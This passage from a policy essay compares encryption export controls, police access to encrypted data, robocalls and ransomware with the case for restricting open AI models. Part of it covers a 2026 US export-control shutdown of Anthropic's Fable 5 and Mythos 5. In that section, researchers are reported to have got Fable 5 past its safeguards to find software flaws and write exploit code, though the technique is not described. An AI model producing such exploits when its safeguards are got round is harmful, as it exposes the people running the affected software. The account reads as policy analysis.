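In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot, could alter a browser's opening request so that it asked for an export-grade key. The website replied with a weak 512-bit RSA key, which many browsers accepted because of a programming error, even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker then had to split the key's number into its two primes, which took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same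 export-grade key for days or weeks, so splitting one number could expose many connections. More than a third of websites with trusted certificates, including the NSA's, were vulnerable at the time of the announcement.

Two months later David Adrian and colleagues described Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on a key. This method uses a large prime number, which many servers can share. After a week of calculations for one 512-bit prime, the researchers needed about a minute to break each connection that used it. Since 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime, one week's work put 7% of the million most popular websites at risk.

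Browser makers fixed both flaws quickly, and there is no public evidence that criminals exploited either on a large scale. Such an attack would mostly have harmed people the controls were never aimed at. Vermeer adds that researchers found a related weakness in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries. A restriction that weakens a product can therefore do harm long after its purpose has gone, while withholding the product does not leave this kind of flaw behind.

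### How police and intelligence services adapted

Encryption hides what a message says but usually not who sent it, when, or from where. Police have used this information, called metadata, more as phones have produced more of it. In a robbery case that reached the US Supreme Court in 2017, the FBI had obtained 12,898 records of one suspect's location over 127 days from his phone companies, without having to decrypt anything. The court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for such records.

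Police also search phones directly, since messages are readable once a phone is unlocked. In 2016 the Justice Department went to court to make Apple help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. It dropped the case when an outside company found a way in. By 2020 at least 2,000 American law enforcement agencies had bought tools for extracting data from phones, according to Upturn, a research group that campaigns on technology and justice.

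Some agencies attacked the services that sold encrypted phones to criminals. EncroChat had about 60,000 customers who paid for phones with encrypted messaging and a code that wiped the contents. In 2020 French police found its servers in France and used them to install software that copied messages from customers' phones. The encryption still worked, but the police could read messages before the phone encrypted them or after it decrypted them. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 6,558 resulting arrests worldwide by June 2023.

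The FBI went further with ANOM, an encrypted phone service that it secretly ran with an informant's help. The app attached a key to each message so that the authorities could read a copy. More than 12,000 devices reached criminals in over 100 countries, and by the time police revealed the operation in June 2021, they had collected 27 million messages and arrested more than 800 people. ANOM was effectively the Clipper scheme run in secret, and criminals chose it because they believed the authorities could not read their messages.

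These methods cost more than a wiretap and raise legal problems. French police copied messages from EncroChat phones across Europe without first identifying each user as a suspect, and defence lawyers in several countries challenged the evidence. The operations also depended on criminals buying special phones. Police cannot easily do the same to WhatsApp or Signal, which millions of other people also use.

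### How much the police still lose

Annual US court reports on authorised wiretaps show that encryption became a much larger obstacle to wiretapping after the controls ended. In 2000 the police encountered encryption in 22 cases and could still read the messages in all of them. In 2013 state police encountered it in 41 cases and could not read the messages in 9. In 2019 state police encountered it in 343 cases and could not read the messages in 334, while federal agents encountered it in 121 and could not read them in 104.

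Those cases were about one in seven of the 3,225 wiretaps authorised in 2019. But the share understates the difficulty encryption causes, because police have little reason to apply for a wiretap they expect to be unreadable. The figures also do not show how many of the investigations failed, since police may have had other evidence.

The FBI overstated the number of locked phones it could not open. Its director, Christopher Wray, said repeatedly that agents had been unable to open almost 7,800 devices in the year to September 2017, despite having legal authority to search them. In May 2018 the bureau admitted that it had counted many phones more than once while combining three databases. The Washington Post reported an internal estimate of about 1,200. That still represents many investigations, but the bureau had used the larger number to argue publicly for new powers.

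The police case against end-to-end encryption is strongest on child abuse. Companies that can read users' messages can compare pictures with known abuse images and report matches, but with end-to-end encryption only the sender and recipient can read the messages. Meta began making this encryption the default on Messenger in December 2023. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 36.2 million reports from all companies that year, and reports covering 29.2 million incidents in 2024. The center linked part of the drop to encryption. Metadata and other evidence can help police investigate a known suspect, but are much less useful for finding abuse that nobody has reported.

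British and European governments have therefore kept looking for ways to read encrypted data. In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, according to press reports. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from Britain the next month and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August the American director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order that covered only British users.

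The European Commission proposed in 2022 to let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for child abuse. EU governments agreed in November 2025 on a version without compulsory scanning, which they then had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Both disputes continued into 2026, about 25 years after the United States relaxed its controls.

Opponents argue that nobody can build a way into encrypted systems that only the police can use. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and, in some cases, reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging, which the FBI had described for years as an obstacle.

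### Vermeer's assessment of the controls

Vermeer judges that the American controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But motivated users still obtained it, probably including the people who most worried the intelligence agencies. The controls also cost American companies sales, slowed the use of encryption at home and left lasting distrust of the NSA. They were not a complete failure, since delay was part of their purpose, but they mainly delayed people who were not looking for strong encryption, many of whom needed its protection.

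Vermeer then asks which past technology AI resembles. If dangerous AI needs great resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, controls like those on nuclear technology might work. If AI poses little risk, governments could largely leave it to private bodies, as they did with the internet. The third possibility, that AI is both accessible and dangerous, matters most for open models.

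Vermeer advises caution about repeating the encryption controls more strictly for AI, even if the danger is greater. Model weights, like encryption software, are much harder to control than uranium, as Kapoor and Narayanan also argue. Vermeer adds that American free-speech law may protect the publication of weights. If people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers, governments will also have no special equipment to control. Strict rules would then hurt American companies and turn them against the government without keeping the capability from determined users.

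Vermeer thinks the spread of encryption probably posed smaller national security risks than people expect from AI. Failed controls could therefore matter more for AI, and the encryption case does not show that accessible AI is safe. Vermeer suggests looking instead to genetic engineering, where scientists in the 1970s voluntarily paused some experiments, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on safety rules. But unlike AI developers, those scientists belonged to a small community that broadly agreed on the risks. Vermeer notes that AI developers promptly ignored a 2023 call for a pause.

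### The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 began with an export control. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give either version to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, notes that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

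Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night because it could not check each user's nationality, though Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

The US government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that exposed minor, previously known flaws. It agreed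 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later testing, every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration attack, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. This supported Anthropic on one important point, though the company ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation carried out such assessments, but he did not describe the findings.

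The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, the same idea that once worried cryptographers at conferences. But Fable 5 users only send questions and receive answers; they never see the weights. The Commerce Department had traditionally treated such online computing as a service outside its export rules. Lutnick also cited a rule about foreign military intelligence without saying how the models would assist such intelligence work. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked him to explain this and to say whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

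On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list at any time (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter). On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

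### Published code and hosted models

One reading is that export controls failed again. The order took a tool away from defenders, as R Street objected, while weaker models with the same disputed ability remained available. If Kimi K2.7 could produce the demonstration, people could still get that ability after Fable 5 was turned off.

The security engineer Alec Muffett expects such controls to fail for closed models too. His *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* compares model weights with encryption and with the source code of the Unix operating system, which AT&T tried to keep under legal restrictions. University programmers copied it anyway, and the free system Linux eventually replaced most versions of Unix. But by Muffett's dates, this took about 20 years, from 1975 to 1995. Even a two-year delay would help hospitals that are trying to replace insecure equipment.

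On the other reading, the order showed that the government can cut off access to a hosted model through the company that runs it, which it cannot do with published code. A letter to one company made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide within hours. PGP, by contrast, had been on the internet for more than a year and a half when investigators opened their case against Zimmermann, and prosecuting him could not have recalled any copies. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before a release. The government was already using this influence elsewhere. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

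The second reading is right about controlling a particular model, and the first is right about controlling a capability. The Commerce Department showed that it could shut off an American company's service, but not that doing so prevented any attack. Such an order can delay access to a capability only until someone publishes comparable weights, and GLM-5.3 appeared less than seven weeks after the controls ended. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help after such weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

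Encryption also differs from AI in that it mainly protects its user. It can conceal a crime, and ransomware gangs use it to lock victims' files, but it cannot find a way into a hospital's network. A capable AI model can help an attacker break in, as well as help the hospital repair its software. The National Research Council's favourable verdict on encryption therefore does not automatically apply to AI.

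The burden of adapting would also fall on different people. When encryption spread, it fell mostly on police forces and intelligence agencies, which had budgets, legal powers and other sources of evidence. They could buy phone-cracking tools or spend years running a fake phone company. A school or a water utility facing AI-assisted attacks has no comparable fallback.

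## Robocalls and ransomware: two harms that persisted

People who defend open release tend to choose examples of harms that declined. Counterfeit banknotes became rarer, most spam stopped reaching inboxes, and worms like Slammer largely disappeared. Robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice) and ransomware (programs that lock a victim's files until the victim pays) also rely on technology that anyone can get, but both are still common after more than a decade of countermeasures.

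### Cheap calls and false numbers

Congress restricted automated calls in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 because Americans disliked them. Making millions of calls was expensive then, because the caller had to rent telephone lines and pay for long-distance calls by the minute. Internet telephony removed most of that cost. It turns a call into data, so someone in another country can dial American numbers all day with a computer, an internet connection and an account at a small telephone company.

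Internet calling also made the caller's number easy to fake. On the old network, the telephone company's equipment usually supplied the number, but an internet caller's software fills it in, much as an email program fills in the "From" line. Some callers have honest reasons to change the number, such as displaying a company's main number, so telephone companies could not simply forbid it.

The Florida telemarketer Adrian Abramovich made more than 96 million calls in the last three months of 2016, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator. The calls displayed numbers that looked local to the person answering. The FCC fined him $120 million, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the agency had collected only $6,790 of the $208 million in fines it had imposed on robocallers since 2015.

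### Signed calls

The main technical defence is STIR/SHAKEN, which resembles the sender checks used for email. The telephone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that covers the caller's number and a rating. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and a C means only that it knows where the call entered its network. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the rating to decide whether to block the call or label it as probable spam.

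Congress set a June 2021 deadline for signing calls. But the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025) explains that signatures travel only over internet-based networks, so a call loses its signature if it crosses older equipment. The law lets companies delay compliance for that equipment until a workable alternative is available, and the FCC was still assessing alternatives in 2025. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed that month, up from about 43% in early 2025. This was the highest share that TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, had recorded.

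Small telephone companies account for much of the gap, partly because replacing old equipment is expensive. TNS (2026), which sells call-screening services, found signatures on 85% of the calls that the largest companies exchanged in 2025, but on only 17.5% of those between smaller ones.

A caller with a valid signature may still be dishonest, and the ratings are only moderately useful for identifying robocalls. In TransNexus's figures for August 2026, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls rated A, the best rating, and 7.8% of those rated C. Out of every 1,000 calls received, 338 had an A and 80 had a C, so about five were robocalls with an A and six were robocalls with a C. A company that blocked every C-rated call would stop those six robocalls and 74 other calls, but would still deliver the five A-rated robocalls.

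### Telephone companies that profit from robocalls

Some telephone companies also give A ratings to customers who do not deserve them. TransNexus found that the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave an A to 71% of their calls. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) gives a likely reason: these companies are paid according to how many calls they carry. The robocalls usually harm other companies' customers.

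The FCC cites an analysis by the conferencing company ZipDX in which 25 companies carried 80% of the illegal calls it examined, while 10,872 had registered in the FCC's robocall database. Those 25 seem to be as narrow a chokepoint as the banks that served spammers, since other telephone companies could refuse their calls, but often the other companies don't refuse them. In one case the FCC describes, they kept accepting scam calls from a company called SK Teleco even though repeated investigations had traced such calls to it.

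The FCC has become stricter. In August 2025 it removed about 1,200 companies from the database, so all others must refuse their calls. In November 2026 it cut off eight more for ignoring requests to trace illegal calls (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). It also barred several Chinese companies from obtaining American numbers directly, according to *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026). But the owners of a banned company can start another. In May 2026 the FCC proposed that telephone companies verify the ownership, address and legal record of any company before accepting its calls.

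Robocalls persist even though a fix exists and a regulator can impose much of it. Not every telephone company has had an incentive to pay for the fix and turn away profitable customers, and the authorities have struggled to reach callers abroad.

### Call volumes and fraud losses

The call-blocking company YouMail, which estimates national totals from its own users' phones, counted 30.5 billion robocalls to Americans in 2017 and 58.5 billion in 2019. The total fell in 2020, when the pandemic closed call centres, and has since stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives 52.8 billion for 2024 and 52.5 billion for 2025. These totals include appointment reminders and other legitimate messages. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49% of robocalls in July 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

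The FCC's removals may have helped for a few months. Robocalls reached a multi-year low in October 2025, and YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) put the volume for 2026 roughly 13% below the previous year's. But the June total was only 4.6% lower than a year earlier, and July's 4.35 billion about matched July 2025. Spam had recovered similarly after McColo went offline.

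Losses have grown even though the number of calls has not. Americans reported to the FTC that they lost $436 million in 2020 and $948 million in 2024 to frauds that began with a phone call. Some of those calls came from live callers, and many victims never report a fraud, so the figures measure robocall losses only roughly. The FCC's 2025 notice cites an estimate of $13.5 billion for 2020, which includes wasted time and annoyance as well as fraud.

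### Cloned voices

AI can now imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall in which a fake President Joe Biden suggested that they skip the state's primary election (Swenson, 2026, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*). The political consultant Steve Kramer had arranged the calls. They displayed the number of an uninvolved local Democrat, yet Lingo Telecom, which put them on the network, had given them an A rating. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo agreed to pay $1 million.

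In a ruling published 18 days after the calls, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC confirmed that an AI-generated voice is "artificial" under the 1991 law. Callers who use one therefore need the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies and a few exempted cases. They must also say who is responsible for the call and, if they are selling something, offer a way to opt out. The ruling does not prohibit AI voices for callers who have consent, although the FCC headed its news release "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal".

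The ruling made it easier for state attorneys general to sue, but a criminal who imitates someone's grandchild to get money was already breaking the law. The ruling is more likely to deter political groups, which the authorities can easily find. One of them, the Club for Growth, has asked the FCC to let campaigns call mobile phones with recorded or AI voices without consent, arguing that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages. The request was still pending on 20 October 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

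There is little evidence on how often criminals use cloned voices. The FCC's ruling relies on news reports, including one about a mother who heard what sounded like her kidnapped daughter. AARP, which represents older Americans, also warns that AI voices make scams more convincing but gives no numbers. In 2022 the FTC received about 5,100 reports of phone scammers who posed as a relative or friend. The victims lost $11 million, out of $798 million for all phone fraud that year. Since those reports include calls without any cloning, cloned voices of relatives and friends can have accounted for only a tiny part of reported losses in 2022. The tools have improved since, and criminals can also use them to imitate a manager or a bank employee.

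In 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested whether people could tell AI voice clones from real voices. Listeners who heard a real voice and its clone thought both belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time. A worried parent on a poor phone line would probably do worse. The safest response, as with a suspicious email from a supplier, is to ring a known number, but frightened people have to remember to do it.

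### How ransomware became a business

In December 1989 the American biologist Joseph Popp mailed out about 20,000 floppy disks presented as information about AIDS. A program on the disk eventually scrambled the file names on the recipient's computer and displayed a demand for at least $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Researchers found the key inside the program and gave victims a free repair tool. Collecting the money by mail was also slow and risky.

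Public-key encryption removed the first weakness. Modern ransomware typically makes a new secret key on the victim's computer, encrypts the files with it, then encrypts that key with the criminal's public key and deletes the unencrypted copy. Researchers who take the program apart find only the public key, which cannot unlock the files. Bitcoin removed the second weakness, because people can receive it without giving their names and no bank can refuse or reverse the payment. CryptoLocker combined public-key encryption with Bitcoin payment in September 2013, and others copied it.

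Anyone can see every bitcoin transfer, so the currency is not fully anonymous. In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, paid a gang about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the FBI traced and recovered most of the coins a month later. But criminals in a country that does not cooperate with the police can often cash out before the coins are recovered. Issuers of some other digital currencies can freeze stolen funds, but most ransom payments are still in bitcoin, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).

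Criminals also divided up the work. Developers rent ransomware to "affiliates", who carry out the attacks. LockBit, for several years the largest such service, let affiliates keep about 80% of each ransom. Other criminals, called initial access brokers, break into organisations and sell access to them. *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) reports that the average price of access fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. According to The Record, the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis found about $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025, less than 2% of what victims paid in ransoms. So for a small expense, criminals can now buy the skills that once limited who could attack a hospital.

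### WannaCry and NotPetya

The WannaCry ransomware worm began spreading on 12 May 2017 and reached more than 200,000 Windows computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier for the flaw the worm used.

The attack code came from the NSA, which had kept the flaw secret for years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the code, known as EternalBlue, in April 2017, after the patch came out. This is one of the clearest cases of publication helping attackers. WannaCry's makers, whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean, would otherwise have needed to find or buy a similarly powerful attack.

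The attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England, and hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The British government later put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Britain's National Audit Office found that the infected organisations had left Windows unpatched or used versions that Microsoft no longer supported. The NHS had sent warnings in March and April, but the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether hospitals had acted on them. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins limited the damage by chance when he registered a web address he had found in the program, which turned out to stop it from spreading. The attackers collected only about $140,000.

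NotPetya appeared six weeks later, on 27 June. Russian military hackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used, and sent out the malware as a software update. It demanded a ransom, but nobody could restore the files even after paying, because it was designed to destroy data. It used EternalBlue to enter unpatched computers and then stole passwords from them to enter patched ones. A company therefore needed Microsoft's patch on every computer in its network, and even that did not always protect it.

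The NotPetya attack forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the company had lost every copy of the data that controlled access to its network except one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine before the attack. The White House estimated NotPetya's total damage at more than $10 billion. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian officers with this and other attacks, but none of them has stood trial.

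### Ransom payments since 2019

The table shows the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced. The totals up to 2022 come from its early 2024 report and the others from later reports. The 2025 figure comes from its 2026 report, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*.

| Year | Ransoms traced | Events that affected the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $220 million | Gangs begin to steal data before locking it |
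| 2020 | $905 million | Gangs pursue larger organisations |
| 2021 | $983 million | The Colonial Pipeline attack |
| 2022 | $567 million | War in Ukraine disrupts Russian-speaking gangs, and more victims refuse |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | Larger demands, and mass data theft through the file-transfer program MOVEit |
| 2024 | $892 million | Police seize LockBit's servers, and its rival BlackCat shuts down |
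| 2025 | $820 million | More claimed attacks, but fewer victims pay |

These figures are minimums because tracing companies count only payments they can link to crime with near certainty (Marrinan, 2026, *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*). Chainalysis raises its totals as it identifies more criminal accounts, and the amount for 2025 may eventually exceed $900 million, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Such a revision could erase the apparent fall from 2024 to 2025, but the fall from 2023 is too large to be erased this way.

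Victims have become less willing to pay ransoms. Coveware negotiates with gangs on victims' behalf, and its parent company, Veeam, reports that the share of Coveware's clients who paid fell from 77% to 20% over six years. Many organisations can now restore locked files from backups. Paying can also break sanctions law, and it doesn't reliably protect stolen data. When police seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, they found that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete.

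Many gangs adapted to backups, which can restore locked files but can't undo a theft, by stealing data and threatening to publish it, often without locking anything. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that only 15% of clients facing such threats paid in the second quarter of 2026. A few large payments still raised the average ransom to $1.88 million, while the median was $150,000. Law firms made some of the largest payments, to a gang whose members pose as technical support in phone calls to employees and have even done so in person at offices.

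Sophos (2026) surveyed organisations that had suffered attacks and found much less change. Of those whose data attackers had encrypted, 48% paid the ransom, close to the average of the previous four years. Both results can be right if refusal has grown mainly among victims of data theft, whom the Sophos figure leaves out. Coveware's clients also have professional advice, which smaller victims often lack. Recovery cost the surveyed organisations $1.7 million on average, whether or not they paid, so a fall in ransoms does not mean an equal fall in harm.

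It is also hard to tell how fast attacks are increasing. Gangs claimed nearly 8,000 victims on their public leak sites in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. But the sites mostly list victims who have not paid, so the count rises when more victims refuse to pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. The FBI received 2,047 ransomware complaints in 2019, 3,729 in 2021 and 3,156 in 2024.

Two conditions were missing here. No single authority could make every hospital, school and small company install patches and keep backups, the way Microsoft could change Windows or a central bank could change its notes. The police also could not reach many offenders. They named LockBit's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev in May 2024, but he was in Russia, and the group released a new version of its program in September 2025. Victims had a reason to pay for protection, but many small ones lacked the money or staff.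 Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that criminals and state-backed hackers increasingly share the same hosting and proxy services, so attacking these suppliers may work better than pursuing each gang.

### Whether the remaining harm is tolerable

Both histories can be read more favourably. Robocall complaints to the FTC fell from 3.4 million in the 2021 financial year to 1.1 million in 2024, and complaints to the FCC also declined, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*. Ransom payments are well below their 2023 peak, although attackers are at least as active. Telephones, hospitals and pipelines still work. Adaptation, as Bernardi and colleagues use the term, only has to reduce harm, so call screening, backups and refusal to pay all count. A society may also reasonably accept some fraud if preventing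 it would mean giving up cheap calls or strong encryption.

This improvement is a fair reason not to call the two cases complete failures, but some of it comes from people using the telephone less. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, only 19% of Americans said they generally answered calls from unknown numbers. People who don't answer lose less to fraud and have less to complain about, but they also miss calls from doctors and employers. Reported losses to phone fraud more than doubled between 2020 and 2024, while complaints about robocalls fell.

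National totals also don't show whom ransomware harms. Researchers at the University of Minnesota compared American hospitals before and during attacks, and estimated in 2023 that from 2016 to 2021 ransomware killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance for older people. In June 2024 an attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals, delayed thousands of appointments and operations. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

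## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table answers the six questions from the first section for every case, with robocalls and ransomware in separate rows.

| Case | What people feared, and what happened | How long defence took | Who had to act | What limited the damage of one misuse | Effect of restriction, and whether the tool helped defenders | Cost and remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
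| Photo editing | Photographs would stop being evidence. Editors tightened their checks, but viewers still miss many fakes | 12 years from Photoshop to the first journal's screening, longer elsewhere | Newspapers, journals, websites | Editors can retract a picture, but not the humiliation it causes | Hardly anyone tried restriction. Editors used Photoshop to find edits | Staff time. Faked intimate images, distrust of real pictures |
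| Banknotes | Anyone could print money. Canadian fakes rose 26-fold, then fell | More than a decade | The central bank, with shops and police | The note's face value | Detection code had an unknown effect. Home printers did not help the bank | New notes and machines. Tens of thousands of fakes a year |
| Spam | Advertising would swamp email. It did, but filters hid most of it | About 15 years from the first commercial spam to the peak | Mail providers, card networks | Usually a moment's attention | The US law did little. Free filters helped | Lost mail, dominance of large providers. Phishing |
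| Worms | Computers would fail in huge numbers. Some outbreaks came close, then became rare | 16 years from the Morris worm to the default firewall | Microsoft, and owners of other devices | Owners could usually clean or reinstall the machine | Nobody seriously tried restriction. Access to worms gave defenders little | Perhaps $100 billion in 2000–06. Quieter malware |
| Hacking tools | Chaos on the internet. It did not come, but many sites stayed insecure | 28 years from the first fuzzer to OSS-Fuzz | Software makers, administrators | In 1995, there was little to steal | Governments left the tools alone. Defenders gained once someone paid to run them | Constant patching. Organisations without security staff |
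| Encryption | Police and spies would lose their sources. They lost many wiretaps and found other evidence | About 20 years, and the dispute continues | Police and intelligence agencies | Encryption can hide a crime but not commit it | Controls slowed ordinary users. Encryption protects whoever uses it | Weak keys left in browsers. Undetected child abuse |
| Robocalls | Nuisance and fraud. Both continue | Still incomplete 35 years after the first law | Thousands of telephone companies | A few minutes, or a victim's savings | The law restrained honest callers. Dialling software did not help recipients | Unanswered calls. Rising fraud losses |
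| Ransomware | Lost files. Hospitals also had to cancel care | Payments are below their peak after 13 years, but attacks are not | Every organisation with a computer | Backups, if the victim has them | Police disrupted gangs for a time. Published attack code helped attackers | Recovery costs, stolen data, deaths |

The harm from counterfeit banknotes, ordinary spam and fast-spreading worms fell sharply. Photo editing, hacking tools and encryption had mixed outcomes, and robocalls and ransomware persisted.

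### Which conditions mattered

If society adapted successfully without a condition in even one case, that condition is not necessary, and if the harm persisted despite the condition, the condition is not sufficient.

A society can learn from misuse only if it survives the misuse. This claim rests on logic, because society survived in all eight cases and comparing them therefore cannot test it. It also helped when people could see the harm. Banks find fake notes, and nobody could overlook the Slammer worm, whereas later password-stealing programs lasted partly because computer owners did not notice them. But visible harm is not sufficient, since robocalls are impossible to miss and have not stopped. OSS-Fuzz is evidence that it is not necessary either, because it searches for software flaws without waiting for an attack.

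Defenders needed years in every success, though robocalls show that time alone achieves little. Slammer showed that the time before an attack mattered most. The PHP flaws of October 2026 are a partial counterexample to the need for years, because large hosting companies could protect their customers quickly, but the industry had already spent two decades building the ways to distribute patches that made this possible.

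In the three clear successes, a few organisations also had the power to impose a fix. The Bank of Canada could replace every note, Microsoft could change Windows, and the large mail providers could set terms for senders. The floppy-disk viruses of the early 1990s suggest that such power is not always necessary. Nobody could make every computer owner run a scanner, but the viruses spread slowly enough that partial protection kept them below the epidemic threshold. A faster threat probably requires someone who can act for everyone. Robocalls show that having this power is not enough, since the FCC could order telephone companies to refuse suspect calls but acted slowly.

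It helped when offenders depended on someone who could stop them, but this was not necessary. Spammers needed banks to take card payments, and counterfeiters had to get each note past a cashier. Worm authors needed neither a bank nor a buyer, yet worms declined anyway. Robocallers depend on telephone companies, but some of those companies earn money from the calls.

Defenders could reduce harm without benefiting from the tool attackers used. The Bank of Canada got no help from home printers against counterfeiters, yet it achieved one of the largest reductions in harm. Access to the tool was also not enough, because software makers could have used fuzzers from 1990 and mostly did not. This weakens the historical argument for openness, which relies heavily on fuzzers and encryption.

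In every success, someone had a reason to pay for defence. Microsoft wanted to keep selling Windows, mail providers wanted to keep their users, and the Bank of Canada wanted people to trust its money. Telephone companies had weaker reasons, and some had reasons to do the opposite. The Reuters scandal is the strongest case against this condition, because unpaid bloggers found the altered photograph, but Reuters still had to pay for the review that followed. Ransomware shows that a motive is not enough. A small hospital has strong reasons to protect itself but may have nobody to do the work.

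So survivable misuse, time to prepare, and a defender with both motive and means look necessary. Central authority looks nearly so, while visible harm, chokepoints and useful tools only helped. This ranking is a judgement, because eight cases are too few to test the 128 possible combinations of seven conditions. The cases also overlap, since worms built some of the botnets that sent spam and Google appears in several of the histories.

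A condition can also matter without being necessary. *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) makes this point about research on revolutions, where a foreign threat may make revolution more likely without always causing one. Showing such an effect means comparing how often the outcome occurs with and without the condition, and eight hand-picked cases are too few for that.

### Cases chosen for their outcome

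*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how a list of successes can mislead. Scholars trying to explain rapid economic growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helped an economy grow.

Geddes tested this by scoring developing countries from 1 (free unions and frequent strikes) to 4 (banned or state-controlled unions, or severe violence against workers) and comparing the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, the score accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample of developing countries, it accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Geddes does not claim to have disproved the theory, since other differences between countries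 could hide an effect, but the correlation that originally supported it did not hold in the larger sample.

Almost anyone could obtain the tool in all eight cases, so its availability cannot explain why some ended better than others. Photo editing, spam, worms and encryption all spread widely and society coped, but automatic dialling and ransomware also spread widely and ended worse.

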